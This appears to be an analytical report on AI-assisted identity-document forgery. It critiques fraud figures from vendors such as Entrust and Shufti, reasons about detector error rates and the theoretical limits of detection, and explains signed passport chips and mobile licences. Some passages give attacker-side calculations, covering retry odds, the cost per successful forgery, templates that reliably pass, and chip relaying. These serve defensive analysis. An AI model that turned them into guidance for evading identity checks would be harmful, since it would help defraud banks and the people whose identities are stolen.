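Companies that sell identity checks also count the forgeries they catch among real applicants, and their annual reports supply many of the fraud figures in the press. These companies profit when customers worry about forgery, and they can count only the fakes they recognise.

### Entrust's twentyfold rise

Entrust, which sells identity checks and other security products, announced in November that sophisticated document fraud had risen twentyfold in a year (Entrust, 2026). The full report, *The Professionalization of Fraud*, covers checks in 195 countries from September 2025 to August 2026. The overall document fraud rate in the report was 2.5%, down from 3.1% a year earlier and the lowest in the report's eight-year history.

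The twentyfold rise reflects a change in the mix of forgeries. Entrust grades the forgeries it catches as easy (obvious faults such as wrong fonts), medium (needing closer inspection) or hard (good enough to pass some advanced checks). The last two columns below show each grade's share multiplied by the overall fraud rate.

| Grade | Share of forgeries, 2025 | Share of forgeries, 2026 | Share of all documents, 2025 | Share of all documents, 2026 |
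|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.8% | 59.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Medium | About 2% | 39% | 0.06% | 1.0% |

Medium forgeries became about 16 times as common, while easy ones halved. Entrust thinks attackers have moved to better tools as simple fakes stopped working. A new grading rule would change the figures in the same way, as would a better detector that catches medium forgeries the old one missed.

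Entrust also reports that deepfake detections rose 165%, to one every three minutes, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier figures. Entrust (2025) reported a 58% rise in deepfaked selfies, and Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns* puts the 2024 rate at one every five minutes. Growth of 58% and then 165% would multiply the 2024 number by 4.2, but going from one every five minutes to one every three multiplies it by only 1.7. Entrust may have changed what it counts as a deepfake.

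The regional figures don't match the overall rise of 165% either. Deepfakes rose 116% in Asia Pacific, 462% in Europe and 2,200% in the Americas. For these to average 165%, Asia Pacific must have had at least 86% of all deepfakes in 2025 and 70% in 2026, yet Entrust says Europe has the largest share. Deepfakes from countries outside the three regions might explain the difference, but Entrust gives no number for them.

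### Shufti's projection and Socure's new fraudsters

Shufti, another seller of identity checks, projects that deepfake identity fraud will rise 495% in 2026, according to Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026). Almost all of the projected increase comes from the smallest of Shufti's four categories.

| Type of deepfake | Share in 2025 | Projected growth | Contribution to the 495% |
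|---|---|---|---|
| Invented faces | 42.3% | 73% | 31 points |
| Manipulated live video | 28.1% | Not given | About 1 point, together with face swaps |
| Face swaps | 17.6% | Not given | See above |
| AI-made documents | 11.9% | 3,892% | 463 points |

If Shufti saw 1,000 deepfakes in 2025, 119 of them were forged documents, and that number would rise to about 4,750 in 2026 under the projection. The other three types together would grow by about 36%. Because the starting number is so small, one large campaign or one new detector could produce most of the rise. Shufti counts attempts, so its figures don't measure how many fakes got through.

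Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts identity fraud at 22.49% of checks for cryptocurrency companies in the first half of 2026. Entrust's rate for the same industry is 5.8%. Shufti and Entrust may have different customers, and Shufti may count kinds of fraud that Entrust leaves out.

In *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, Singal (2026) reports on research by Socure, a US company that also sells identity checks. The research suggests that AI is expanding consumer fraud and may be creating new fraudsters. Socure also found that offenders were targeting more businesses and using genuine identities to evade checks. Someone a company catches for the first time may be new to fraud, or only new to that company's records.

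### How detected fraud can double while real fraud stays level

The number of forgeries a company reports depends on how many people submit and on how many it catches:

reported forgeries = forgeries submitted × share caught

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 forged documents in each of two years and buys better software in between.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
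| Share caught | 30% | 60% |
| Forgeries reported | 300 | 600 |
| Forgeries accepted as genuine | 700 | 400 |

The bank could announce a 100% rise in document fraud in a year when 300 fewer forgeries got through. If forgers instead submitted 2,000 documents in the second year and the bank caught 15% of them, it would again report 300, while the number it accepted rose from 700 to 1,700. Entrust treats its falling fraud rate as evidence of progress, but a detector that missed more forgeries would also lower the rate.

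False alarms can also inflate a count. If the same bank counted every automatic rejection as fraud and wrongly rejected 1% of 99,000 honest applicants, its total would include 990 genuine documents, more than the number of forgeries it caught in either year.

Counts also rise when a company does more checks. Entrust reports that injection attacks grew by 224% in number but only 40% in rate. If both figures refer to the same checks, the number of checks must have grown about 2.3 times, and deepfakes per check would have risen by only about 15%, not 165%. Similarly, reports of social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a genuine customer, rose 75-fold in two years while their share of all reports rose twelvefold, so the total number of reports must have grown about sixfold.

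New customers can change a company's average fraud rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Entrust's document fraud rate is 1.7% in Europe and 5.7% in the Americas. A company with 65% of its checks in Europe and 35% in the Americas would have an overall rate of 3.1%. If the split moved to 80% and 20%, the rate would fall to 2.5%. That would match Entrust's whole decline without any change in either region's rate, although Entrust's real customer mix also includes Asia and is not public.

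The mix may also explain why Entrust's fraud rate roughly doubles between midnight and 3 am UTC. Entrust points out that fewer staff are available then, but those hours are late afternoon and evening in much of the Americas, where the fraud rate is highest.

### What the authorities count

Official bodies have no product to sell, but their figures rarely isolate forged identity documents. Das and colleagues note that in 2024 the FBI and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued alerts confirming that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate documents such as driving licences. The alerts are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often.

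For 2025, Das and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related cybercrime, with losses of over $800 million. The average loss of about $36,000 per complaint suggests that many cases were scams in which victims sent money themselves. Complaints are an especially poor measure of synthetic identities, because an invented person can't report a crime. A real person may not learn that a fraudster has copied their passport until a debt collector calls.

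The US Federal Trade Commission put 2025 losses from consumer fraud of every kind at $15.9 billion, up 27% from 2024 (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). The credit-reporting company Experian thinks actual losses are higher because many people don't report them.

Loss estimates also depend on definitions. Das and colleagues cite a cost of about $27 billion for US identity fraud in 2024, while Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* (2026) gives $47 billion for the same year, which probably includes scams. Das and colleagues also cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston figure of more than $35 billion lost worldwide each year to synthetic identities, with or without a forged document.

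No police force, central bank or international body appears to have published a count of AI-forged identity documents for 2025 or 2026. That includes the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering.

### Searching 20,448 Canadian documents

*Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring undetected forgery. The researchers work for the identity-checking company Persona and could search documents that real applicants had submitted. They looked for groups of documents that resembled each other suspiciously closely, instead of starting with documents that a detector had flagged.

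They first trained a neural network to turn a picture of a document into an embedding of 512 numbers, so that documents with the same layout get similar embeddings. They started with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, hid 60% of each picture of a US identity card and trained the model to reconstruct the missing parts. They then trained it on 15,000 labelled cards from almost all US states to reduce a combined penalty:

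penalty = ArcFace + SupCon + 0.003 × Center

The ArcFace term pushes different layouts apart, the SupCon term pulls cards with the same layout together, and the Center term pulls each card towards the average for its layout. Although the network was trained only on US cards, its embeddings also separated Canadian layouts. With a small classifier added, it identified the correct layout out of 19 in 99.83% of cases. Handling unfamiliar layouts matters because a forger's template is also absent from the training data.

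The team then grouped the embeddings of 20,448 Canadian documents, splitting and merging groups and removing outliers over several rounds. Three dense groups lay far from the genuine layouts. Staff inspected them and found printed copies of passports, with a different layout in each group. The groups contained 276 confirmed frauds. Persona's existing detectors and its searches for links such as shared devices had together caught only 54 of them, missing 80%.

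Grouping similar documents helps expose forgeries because those from one source share small faults, as documents made from OnlyFake's templates would. A passport that may look acceptable by itself becomes suspicious when a hundred have the same fault. Investigators need to inspect only a few documents from each group, and they can also search for documents that resemble a confirmed forgery.

Most fraud counts leave out the forgeries that a company missed. This search found some of them, and they made up 1.1% of the collection, so the true share of undetected forgeries in it was at least that high. A further step would be to borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch animals twice and see how many turn up both times:

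total ≈ (caught by first method × caught by second method) ÷ caught by both

The existing tools caught 54 of the 276 frauds that the new search found, so this formula would put their catch rate at about 20% and the total number of forgeries at five times what they had caught. But the formula works only if the two methods are independent and each forgery is equally easy to find. The search found three sets of mass-produced copies, and the existing tools may do much better on other kinds of forgery. Li and colleagues declined to report an overall catch rate because it would mix easy forgeries with difficult ones and Persona's fraud labels are incomplete.

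The search would miss one-off forgeries, and removing outliers may discard small groups. The search would also struggle with a forgery that closely copies the genuine layout, or a genuine card with only the portrait or one date changed, since these should get nearly the same embedding as an authentic card. A stolen genuine document would look normal. Li and colleagues also examined the documents furthest from the centre of their group. Some were screen replays, printed copies or deepfakes, but many were only blurred or badly lit, so investigators can't count every outlier as fraud.

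### How much document fraud involves AI?

No published count gives the share of document fraud that involves AI. The nearest evidence is Entrust's breakdown by type, which separates digital forgeries (altered images of genuine documents) from physical counterfeits (manufactured fakes).

| Share of document fraud | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical counterfeit | 72.7% | 73.2% | 32.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
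| Physical forgery | 4.7% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Digital counterfeit | 9.0% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 7.5% |
| Digital forgery | 13.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

The two digital types made up 36% of the document fraud that Entrust caught in 2026. AI's share could be far lower, because anyone with ordinary editing software can change a picture of a genuine document. It could exceed 36% only if forgers also printed AI-made images or used AI to alter physical cards.

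Biometric Update reported a widely quoted 244% rise in digital forgery in 2024. In the table, digital forgeries rose from 16.7% to 57.5% of document fraud that year, an increase of 244%, so the figure almost certainly describes their share of fraud rather than their number. Microblink's contest page described it as a surge in "AI-driven" forgeries, although Entrust's category includes any edited image, however the forger made it.

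Digital forgeries then fell to half their 2024 share while image generators improved greatly. Forgers may have found that printed cards work better, or detectors may now miss more edited images. A shift in the regional mix of Entrust's customers could also explain the drop, because digital forgeries make up 47.2% of document fraud in Asia Pacific but only 13.4% in the Americas.

The table leaves out stolen genuine documents because the documents themselves are authentic. Entrust says that a "significant share" of injected images and video is genuine material used by impostors, but gives no percentage. For faces, it put deepfakes at one in five biometric fraud attempts in 2025, but it has published no equivalent figure for documents. Shufti's 11.9% is the share of deepfakes that were documents, not the share of forged documents that were deepfakes.

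A company can also label a forgery as AI-made only if it finds a trace of the generator. An AI edit that leaves no trace either passes as genuine or, if another flaw exposes it, counts as an ordinary forgery. In mixed cases like OnlyFake's, where software put a generated face into a conventional template, whether the forgery counts as AI-made depends on the company's definition. In the Canadian search, Li and colleagues identified the 276 frauds as printed passports but did not establish whether AI had helped to make any of them.

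## Theory: why detectors lose accuracy in use

A bank can't work out from a detector's trial error rates alone how many of its rejections will be correct, or how many forgeries will get in over a year. Those numbers also depend on how many applicants are forgers, how often they try again, how their forgeries change, and how much evidence a photograph contains.

### Few applicants are forgers

Suppose 10,000 people apply to open an account at a bank and 1% of them submit a forged document. The bank can buy system 5 or system 6 from the 2025 DHS trial. The table uses the error rates that Biometric Update reported for system 5 and that Microblink reported for its own product, system 6.

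| | System 5 | System 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted | 100 × 13.8% = 13.8 | 100 × 0.88% = 0.9 |
| Forgeries rejected | 86.2 | 99.1 |
| Genuine documents rejected | 9,900 × 0.6% = 59.4 | 9,900 × 3.15% = 311.9 |
| All rejections | 145.6 | 411.0 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 86.2 ÷ 145.6 = 59% | 99.1 ÷ 411.0 = 24% |

System 6 lets in about one forger and system 5 about 14. But three in four of the people whom system 6 rejects are honest, although it is wrong about only one genuine document in 32. Honest applicants outnumber forgers 99 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number. In general,

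share of rejections that are correct = *rC* ÷ (*rC* + (1 − *r*)*F*)

where *r* is the forgers' share of applicants, *C* is the share of forgeries caught and *F* is the false-alarm rate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. System 6 decides 96.9% of the 10,000 cases correctly, while a bank that accepted everyone would be right 99% of the time.

The 1% figure is realistic for fraud in general. *Turning the Tables* (2022) describes eight months of online account applications to a large bank, in which fraud made up between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications, depending on the month. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, report about 1% among more than 500,000 applications, possibly to the same bank. Both papers count fraud of every kind, so the share with a forged document may be lower. The result is very sensitive to this number:

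| Forgers among applicants | Correct rejections, system 5 | Correct rejections, system 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 3% |
| 1% | 59% | 24% |
| 5% | 88% | 62% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a similar example for impersonation in video and voice calls. When attacks become ten times rarer, the defence must raise about a tenth as many false alarms for its warnings to stay equally trustworthy.

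Scores need the same correction. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a paper about software that detects AI-written essays, points out that a score of 98% may not mean a 98% probability that the essay is AI-written. Even if it does, the probability holds only for the mix of cases used to calibrate the software. If half of those cases were forgeries and only 1% of a bank's applicants are forgers, a document with a score of 98% has about a 33% chance of being forged.

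A detector can still be useful, because a bank can review the cases the detector rejects before making a final decision. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using detection to trigger a closer review. System 6 cuts the cases that need review from 10,000 to 411 and raises the share of forgers among them from 1% to 24%. The higher share should also help reviewers, since people tend to miss more fakes when fakes are rare. But the review has to be better than the software, and that is doubtful for AI-made documents because nobody has measured how well reviewers spot them.

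Compared with system 5, system 6 stops 13 more forgeries but also 252 more honest people, about 20 for each extra forgery. It is the better choice if a successful forgery costs the bank more than about 20 times as much as delaying an honest customer. Pombal and colleagues say that banks usually cap false alarms at 5% because rejected customers may go elsewhere. Ho and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. A bank could, for instance, open a limited account after a basic check and ask for more evidence when the customer wants a loan.

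### Forgers can try again

A forger who fails can submit another document. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Attempts | *p* = 0.138 (system 5) | *p* = 0.0088 (system 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 52% | 4% |
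| 20 | 95% | 16% |

On average, a forger needs 1/*p* attempts per success, or about 7 against system 5 and 114 against system 6. At the $15 OnlyFake charged per document, each success costs an average of 15/*p* dollars, or about $109 against system 5 and $1,700 against system 6. Cheaper forgeries can cancel out better detection, since if the price fell to $1.50, a detector would have to miss a tenth as many forgeries to keep the cost of a success the same.

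These calculations use the trial's error rates only for illustration, because the trial used fake cards in front of a camera, while OnlyFake sold pictures. The $15 also leaves out the forger's time, the phone and any fake needed for the liveness check.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that attempts are independent, and a bank can make that assumption false. A limit of three attempts reduces the chance of success against system 5 from 52% to 36%. If the bank also recognises the forger's later applications by the phone, the portrait or a flaw in the template, it can block them after the first rejection, and the chance stays at 14%. The forger then needs a new phone and a new identity for each attempt, which costs far more than $15.

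Attempts can also lack independence in a way that helps the forger. A missed-forgery rate of 14% could mean that every forgery has a 14% chance of passing, or that one template in seven always passes and the other six never do. In the second case, a forger who finds a template that passes pays $15 for each further account instead of $109. But using one template heavily is risky, because a bank can group documents that look alike, as Persona's researchers did.

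Honest people also use second attempts. If system 6 allowed everyone two tries and the errors were independent, it would reject about 10 honest applicants after both tries instead of 312, and accept 1.8 forgeries instead of 0.9. About 91% of its final rejections would then be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a worn licence or a dark room can cause the same error twice. Test results also depend on how a laboratory counts retries. The FIDO Alliance defines a transaction as a sequence of attempts by one user, so the missed-forgery rate per transaction can be higher than the rate per attempt.

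### Forgeries change, and banks see only some of them

A detector learns the traces that past generators left. Many benchmarks test detectors on generators missing from their training data, but *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) points out that these benchmarks often ignore when the generators were released. Training a detector on older generators and testing it on newer ones, in order of release, is more realistic.

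*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), a study of online misinformation, tracked how well detectors identified AI-generated images from early 2023 to late 2025. Performance fell by roughly 16% to 36%, depending on the detector, while the false-alarm rate barely changed. A bank whose detector declined in this way would get little warning, because more forgeries would get through but honest customers would complain no more than before.

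Forgers also adapt on purpose. Pombal and colleagues simulated this by adding two artificial clues to real account applications. The clues helped reveal fraud by one group of applicants in the months used for training, then became useless, as if the fraudsters had changed their methods. Of the 50 models the team trained, those that performed best before the change were not the best after it, because they had relied on the artificial clues and failed to learn other useful patterns. A bank that picks the detector with the highest score on last year's forgeries could likewise miss the one that would work best on new forgeries.

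Forgers also learn faster than banks. A forger finds out quickly whether an application succeeded. The bank knows which documents it rejected, but its records don't distinguish accepted forgeries from genuine documents. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats cases without a fraud label as unverified rather than honest.

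Pombal and colleagues are more optimistic about accepted cases, assuming that the bank eventually learns whether each account is fraudulent. That is plausible for a lender, since fraudsters often use up the credit line quickly. But an unpaid debt doesn't show whether the document was forged, stolen or the customer's own, and a bank may never notice an account used only to pass on criminal money.

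The bank could look for missed forgeries by inspecting a random sample of the applications it accepted. In the example with 10,000 applicants, staff would have to examine about 700 accepted applications to find one forgery that system 5 had missed. For system 6 they would have to examine about 10,900, more than the bank received. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same dilemma for insurers, who can establish fraud only in the claims they investigate. Each investigation used to look for new kinds of fraud leaves one fewer for claims that resemble known fraud.

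Rejections can also mislead a bank, because when it blocks an honest applicant, it never sees the account activity that would have revealed the mistake. Pombal and colleagues simulated a bank that counted all its past rejections as fraud and used them to train the next model. The bank set its models to reject 5% of all honest applicants, but by the fourth round they rejected 30% of honest applicants in the older age group, up from 8% at the start.

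Newer detectors can limit this decline. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents FOX, a detector tested on images from 33 generators. Its average AUC was 0.961 across all 33 and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024, which include GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. Four earlier methods trained on the same data scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14.

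FOX's seemingly small decline in AUC, from 0.961 to 0.934, could matter at the low false-alarm rate a bank might set. If the scores of real and generated pictures followed bell curves of equal width, the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from about 57% to about 42%. The test also covers AI-generated pictures in general, whereas a changed birth date on an authentic card gives a detector much less to find.

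Developers can also retrain often. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites research in which detectors were better at detecting unfamiliar forgeries when their training data included more generators and a wider variety of them. It describes a system that rewards outsiders for supplying new fakes, so the training data keep changing. Identity checks would also need fresh genuine documents, most of which privacy law keeps out of shared collections.

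### The limit in principle

Retraining can't help if the photograph contains too little evidence. Statisticians measure this evidence with total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when genuine and forged pictures follow identical distributions and 1 when no picture could come from both. To calculate it, they compare how common each possible picture is among genuine documents and among forgeries, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum.

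Suppose the only clue in a photograph is the fine pattern behind the text.

| Background pattern | Genuine documents | Forgeries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Slightly broken | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Clearly broken | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and TV is half of that, or 0.2. For any detection rule, the share of forgeries rejected minus the share of genuine documents rejected is at most TV. The best rule here is to reject every document with a broken pattern. It rejects 50% of forgeries and 30% of genuine documents, a gap of 20 points.

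Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, another name for the AUC. At a false-alarm rate *F*, no detector can catch more than *F* + TV of the fakes, or 100% if that sum exceeds 1. Averaging this ceiling over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. The best possible detector for the background pattern reaches only 0.61, because the formula gives an upper limit that some pairs of distributions cannot reach.

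| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most forgeries any detector can catch at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.85 | 0.989 | 86% |

As the last row shows, a detector with an AUROC of almost 0.99 could still miss at least 14% of forgeries at a false-alarm rate that many banks would want.

The proof applies to any two distributions, so it covers pictures of passports as well as text. It can't establish whether TV is small in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better generators reduce TV, and support this with results from a small artificial language and four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For GPT-2, they sorted the texts into five groups and compared only the groups. This can underestimate TV, so it is weak evidence about the full texts. Nobody appears to have estimated TV for forged identity documents.

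Trial results do give a minimum for TV, however. Since the detection rate minus the false alarm rate can't exceed TV, system 6's results imply a TV of at least 0.9912 − 0.0315 = 0.96 for the fake cards in the DHS trial, apart from sampling error. Those fakes could therefore be detected, and the products that missed many of them were worse at it than system 6. This minimum applies only to the fakes in the trial, not to pictures from newer generators.

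The theory for images began separately. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, had already derived error bounds for detecting pictures from GANs, the family of generators that includes StyleGAN. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, then extended the TV argument to deepfake detectors that must give steady answers when an image changes slightly. For a detector whose answer never changes under such noise, the limit has the same form:

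AUROC ≤ ½ + ψ − ψ²/2

Here ψ replaces TV. It grows with the average distance between real and fake images in the detector's internal representation and shrinks as the detector has to tolerate more noise. Saberi and colleagues trained detectors on real and manipulated faces with increasing amounts of noise, and AUROC fell as the detectors became more robust. Identity checks face the same trade-off because customers' phones, lighting and connections all alter the picture.

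Compression can only lower TV or leave it unchanged, because it can erase differences between pictures but can't make identical pictures differ. Suppose it hides the slight breaks in the background pattern, so documents with slight breaks now look intact. Then 95% of genuine documents and 85% of forgeries look intact, and the rest look clearly broken. TV has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, and the highest possible AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.60. Das and colleagues warn that resizing and recompressing a document image can alter the traces that detectors need.

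This rule, the data processing inequality, assumes that genuine and forged pictures go through the same processing. If only the forgeries are compressed, the compression becomes a clue, as one team noticed in FantasyID. The rule also means that a photograph of a card can't contain more evidence than the card does.

More evidence makes detection easier. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the impossibility claim is too pessimistic because investigators can often collect several samples from the same source, such as posts from one social media account. As long as the TV for a single sample is above 0, the TV for a set of independent samples approaches 1 as the set grows. The number of samples needed rises with 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV means collecting about four times as many. *Where's the liability in the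 Generative Era?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to generated images and also concludes that detection remains possible.

Additional samples can help slowly when each one provides only weak evidence. With two independent samples of the background pattern, TV rises only from 0.2 to 0.24, and it takes up to 88 samples to exceed 0.9. One applicant can't supply that many, and several photographs of one card aren't independent because they all show the same faults. A forger who sells hundreds of documents from one template supplies many samples, which is another reason for banks to compare applications.

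A different kind of capture, such as a video of the customer tilting the card, can add more evidence than a repeat of the same one. Schnell explains that additional evidence can't make the best possible detector worse. A check can gather still more if each instruction depends on the applicant's last response, because the next instruction can then be the one that would best separate a genuine applicant from a forger.

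Evidence from outside the picture raises TV in the same way. If the issuing authority's records contradict 60% of forged documents and 1% of genuine ones, that signal alone gives a TV of 0.59, even when the forged pictures are perfect. The gain disappears if the forger uses a real person's data.

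## Checks that rest on digital signatures

Passport chips and mobile driving licences hold data digitally signed by the issuing authority. A bank's software can check that signature mathematically, so the bank doesn't have to judge the document by its appearance.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate but anyone can check with the matching public key. RSA, a widely used method, works like this with toy numbers. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message 5, it raises 5 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

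5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14

The signature is 14. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the published power 3 and take the remainder again:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5

The result matches the message. If a forger changes the message to 6 and keeps the old signature, the check still gives 5, which doesn't match, so it fails. To sign 6, he needs the secret number, which he can work out here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys of the recommended size have more than 600 digits, too long for any known method to factor on existing computers.

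A passport holds much more data than fits in one small number, so the issuer signs a hash of that data. A hash is a short number calculated from a file so that changing one letter gives a completely different result.

### Reading a passport chip

When a customer holds her passport against her phone, the bank's app unlocks the chip with a key it calculates from the passport number, birth date and expiry date, which it reads from the machine-readable zone. This stops strangers from reading a passport that its holder hasn't opened for them, according to ICAO's *Security Mechanisms for MRTDs*, the 2015 edition of the standard for passport chips. The app can then copy the printed details and the portrait from the chip. Fingerprints have a stricter lock, which *ePassport*, a set of university slides, describes as mandatory in the EU. A border guard with authorised equipment can therefore compare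 fingerprints, but a bank normally can't.

The app next checks that the data are authentic, a step called passive authentication. As Privacy by Design's *Passive Authentication (PA)* explains, the issuing authority calculated a hash of each file when it made the passport, signed the list of hashes and stored the signed list on the chip. The app recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the issuing state's public key. If a forger has replaced the portrait, its hash no longer matches the list, and if the forger has also changed the list to match, the signature is no longer valid.

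An exact copy of the chip would pass the signature check, because it contains the same data and the same signature. A separate test, called active authentication in one version, detects copies. *Electronic passports* describes how the chip holds its own private key, which nobody can read out. The phone sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the phone checks that signature with the chip's public key, whose hash is in the issuer's signed list. A copy lacks the private key, so it can't produce a valid signature. But ICAO's *epassport validation roadmap tool system requirements* lists this test as optional, so some genuine passports don't support it. A copy of such a passport still shows the true holder's portrait, so only someone who can pass as the holder could use it.

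A better image generator doesn't help a forger pass either test, because neither one examines a picture. The app can read the machine-readable zone in a flawless picture of a passport, but it has no chip to unlock. A forger could program a blank chip with any name and face, but he would need the state's secret key to sign them. The best product in the 2025 DHS trial missed 0.88% of fake cards, whereas the chance of guessing a valid signature is practically zero. A bank can also require a chip, but it can't require the provenance metadata that some AI companies attach to their images.

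The attacker controls the phone, however. If the app ran the tests itself and told the bank only that the passport had passed, he could alter the app to send that message. The bank avoids this by choosing the random number and checking the signatures on its own computers. The attacker can still use a generator to fake the selfie, which the bank compares with the portrait on the chip.

### Licences and wallets on a phone

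A mobile driving licence is a signed file in a phone's wallet app. The phone holds a private key that belongs to the licence, and uses it to respond to a fresh random number, much as a passport chip does. The holder first has to unlock the key, for example with a PIN. A screenshot of a licence contains neither the signature nor the key, so it fails the electronic check, though it might fool a shop assistant who only glances at the screen.

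The holder can also show part of the licence. The issuer calculates a separate hash for each field and signs the list of hashes. To prove her age, a customer sends her birth date and the signed list, and the recipient can confirm that the date's hash is on it without seeing her address. The issuer mixes a random number into each hash. Otherwise, a recipient could uncover a hidden birth date by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match.

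The European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that each EU country is to offer, uses similar signed credentials. NIST accepts both the European wallet and US mobile licences as evidence of identity. It treats documents very differently depending on whether they carry signed data.

| Document | How to check that it is genuine | How to check whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| Passport with a chip | Issuer's signature | Face comparison, or a code posted to the holder |
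| Ordinary US driving licence | Inspection of its physical security features | Face comparison, or a code posted to the holder |
| Mobile driving licence | Issuer's signature | Holder unlocks the key on the phone |
| EU wallet identity data | Issuer's signature | Holder unlocks the key on the phone |
| Japan's My Number card | Issuer's signature | Holder unlocks the key on the card |

The second row is the main obstacle in the United States, where the driving licence is the usual identity document. A bank that wants to check a digital signature has to ask for a passport or a mobile licence.

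### How many people can use them

According to official figures in *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026), 20 states and one territory offered mobile driver's licences in March 2026. About 71.5 million people could get one, and 8 million of them, or 11%, were using one. On 22 September, Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service, announced that it accepted the licences, partly to counter deepfakes, though at first only from Google's and Samsung's wallets.

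Acceptance elsewhere is patchy. Colorado's mobile licence works at security checkpoints in all the state's airports, according to News From The States' *Coloradans can use mobile driver’s licenses to verify identity at airport security* (2026). In California, more than half of drivers could use a mobile ID by July, but police and most state agencies didn't accept it, as Hernández (2026) reported in *More than half of California drivers can now use a mobile ID*. On 19 November NIST (2026) announced a project to speed up adoption and acknowledged that the licences still had few uses.

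The EU is about to miss its 24 December 2026 deadline for every member country to offer a digital identity wallet. Only three countries had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported on 2 December that a senior Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may be why the official didn't count the early launches.

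Until the wallets arrive, the passport chip is the most widely available signed document for remote checks in Europe, but some countries restrict who may read chips.

### What the US guidelines require

NIST wrote its 2025 guidelines for federal agencies, but other organisations can follow them voluntarily. The guidelines grade evidence as fair, strong or superior, and only documents with the issuer's digital signature can be superior. At the middle of the three assurance levels, an applicant needs one superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair. If a service reads the chip in an applicant's passport, she needs no other evidence at this level. If it only photographs the passport, the passport counts as strong, and she also has to provide something like a driving licence or proof of a phone account. NIST's 10% limits on document errors apply only to checks of images. At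 the highest level, the applicant has to attend a site that the organisation controls, so she can't complete the check at home.

The 2025 revision also added rules on forged media. An organisation must check all images and video from applicants for signs of manipulation. It must test its software on both forged and genuine media, record the missed-forgery rate and disclose it on request to the services that rely on its checks. On video calls, staff must ask for unpredictable actions, such as passing an object between the face and the camera. NIST recommends, but doesn't require, authenticating the camera or phone and looking for traces of known AI generators.

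NIST sets a maximum missed-forgery rate for document checks and another for liveness checks, but none for this analysis. Under the current wording, an organisation could comply with a detector that misses most deepfakes, as long as it tests the detector and reports the result. NIST probably set no limit because forgeries change so quickly that no one could promise much.

### When the signature is valid and the applicant is not

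The chip in a stolen passport will pass every test when a thief holds it against a phone, so the bank then depends on the face comparison. Chip reading would still have stopped the man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO, because he had only copies of his victims' documents. A photograph of a passport shows the details that unlock the chip, but he would also have needed the chip itself.

Das and colleagues warn that chip checks are vulnerable to relaying, in which an attacker passes messages between the bank's reader and a real passport somewhere else. The real chip has the right private key, so it passes the copy test. The test proves that a genuine passport took part, but not that it was beside the applicant's phone. This attack is harder to repeat than sending a picture, because the attacker needs access to a genuine passport during each application and a face that matches it.

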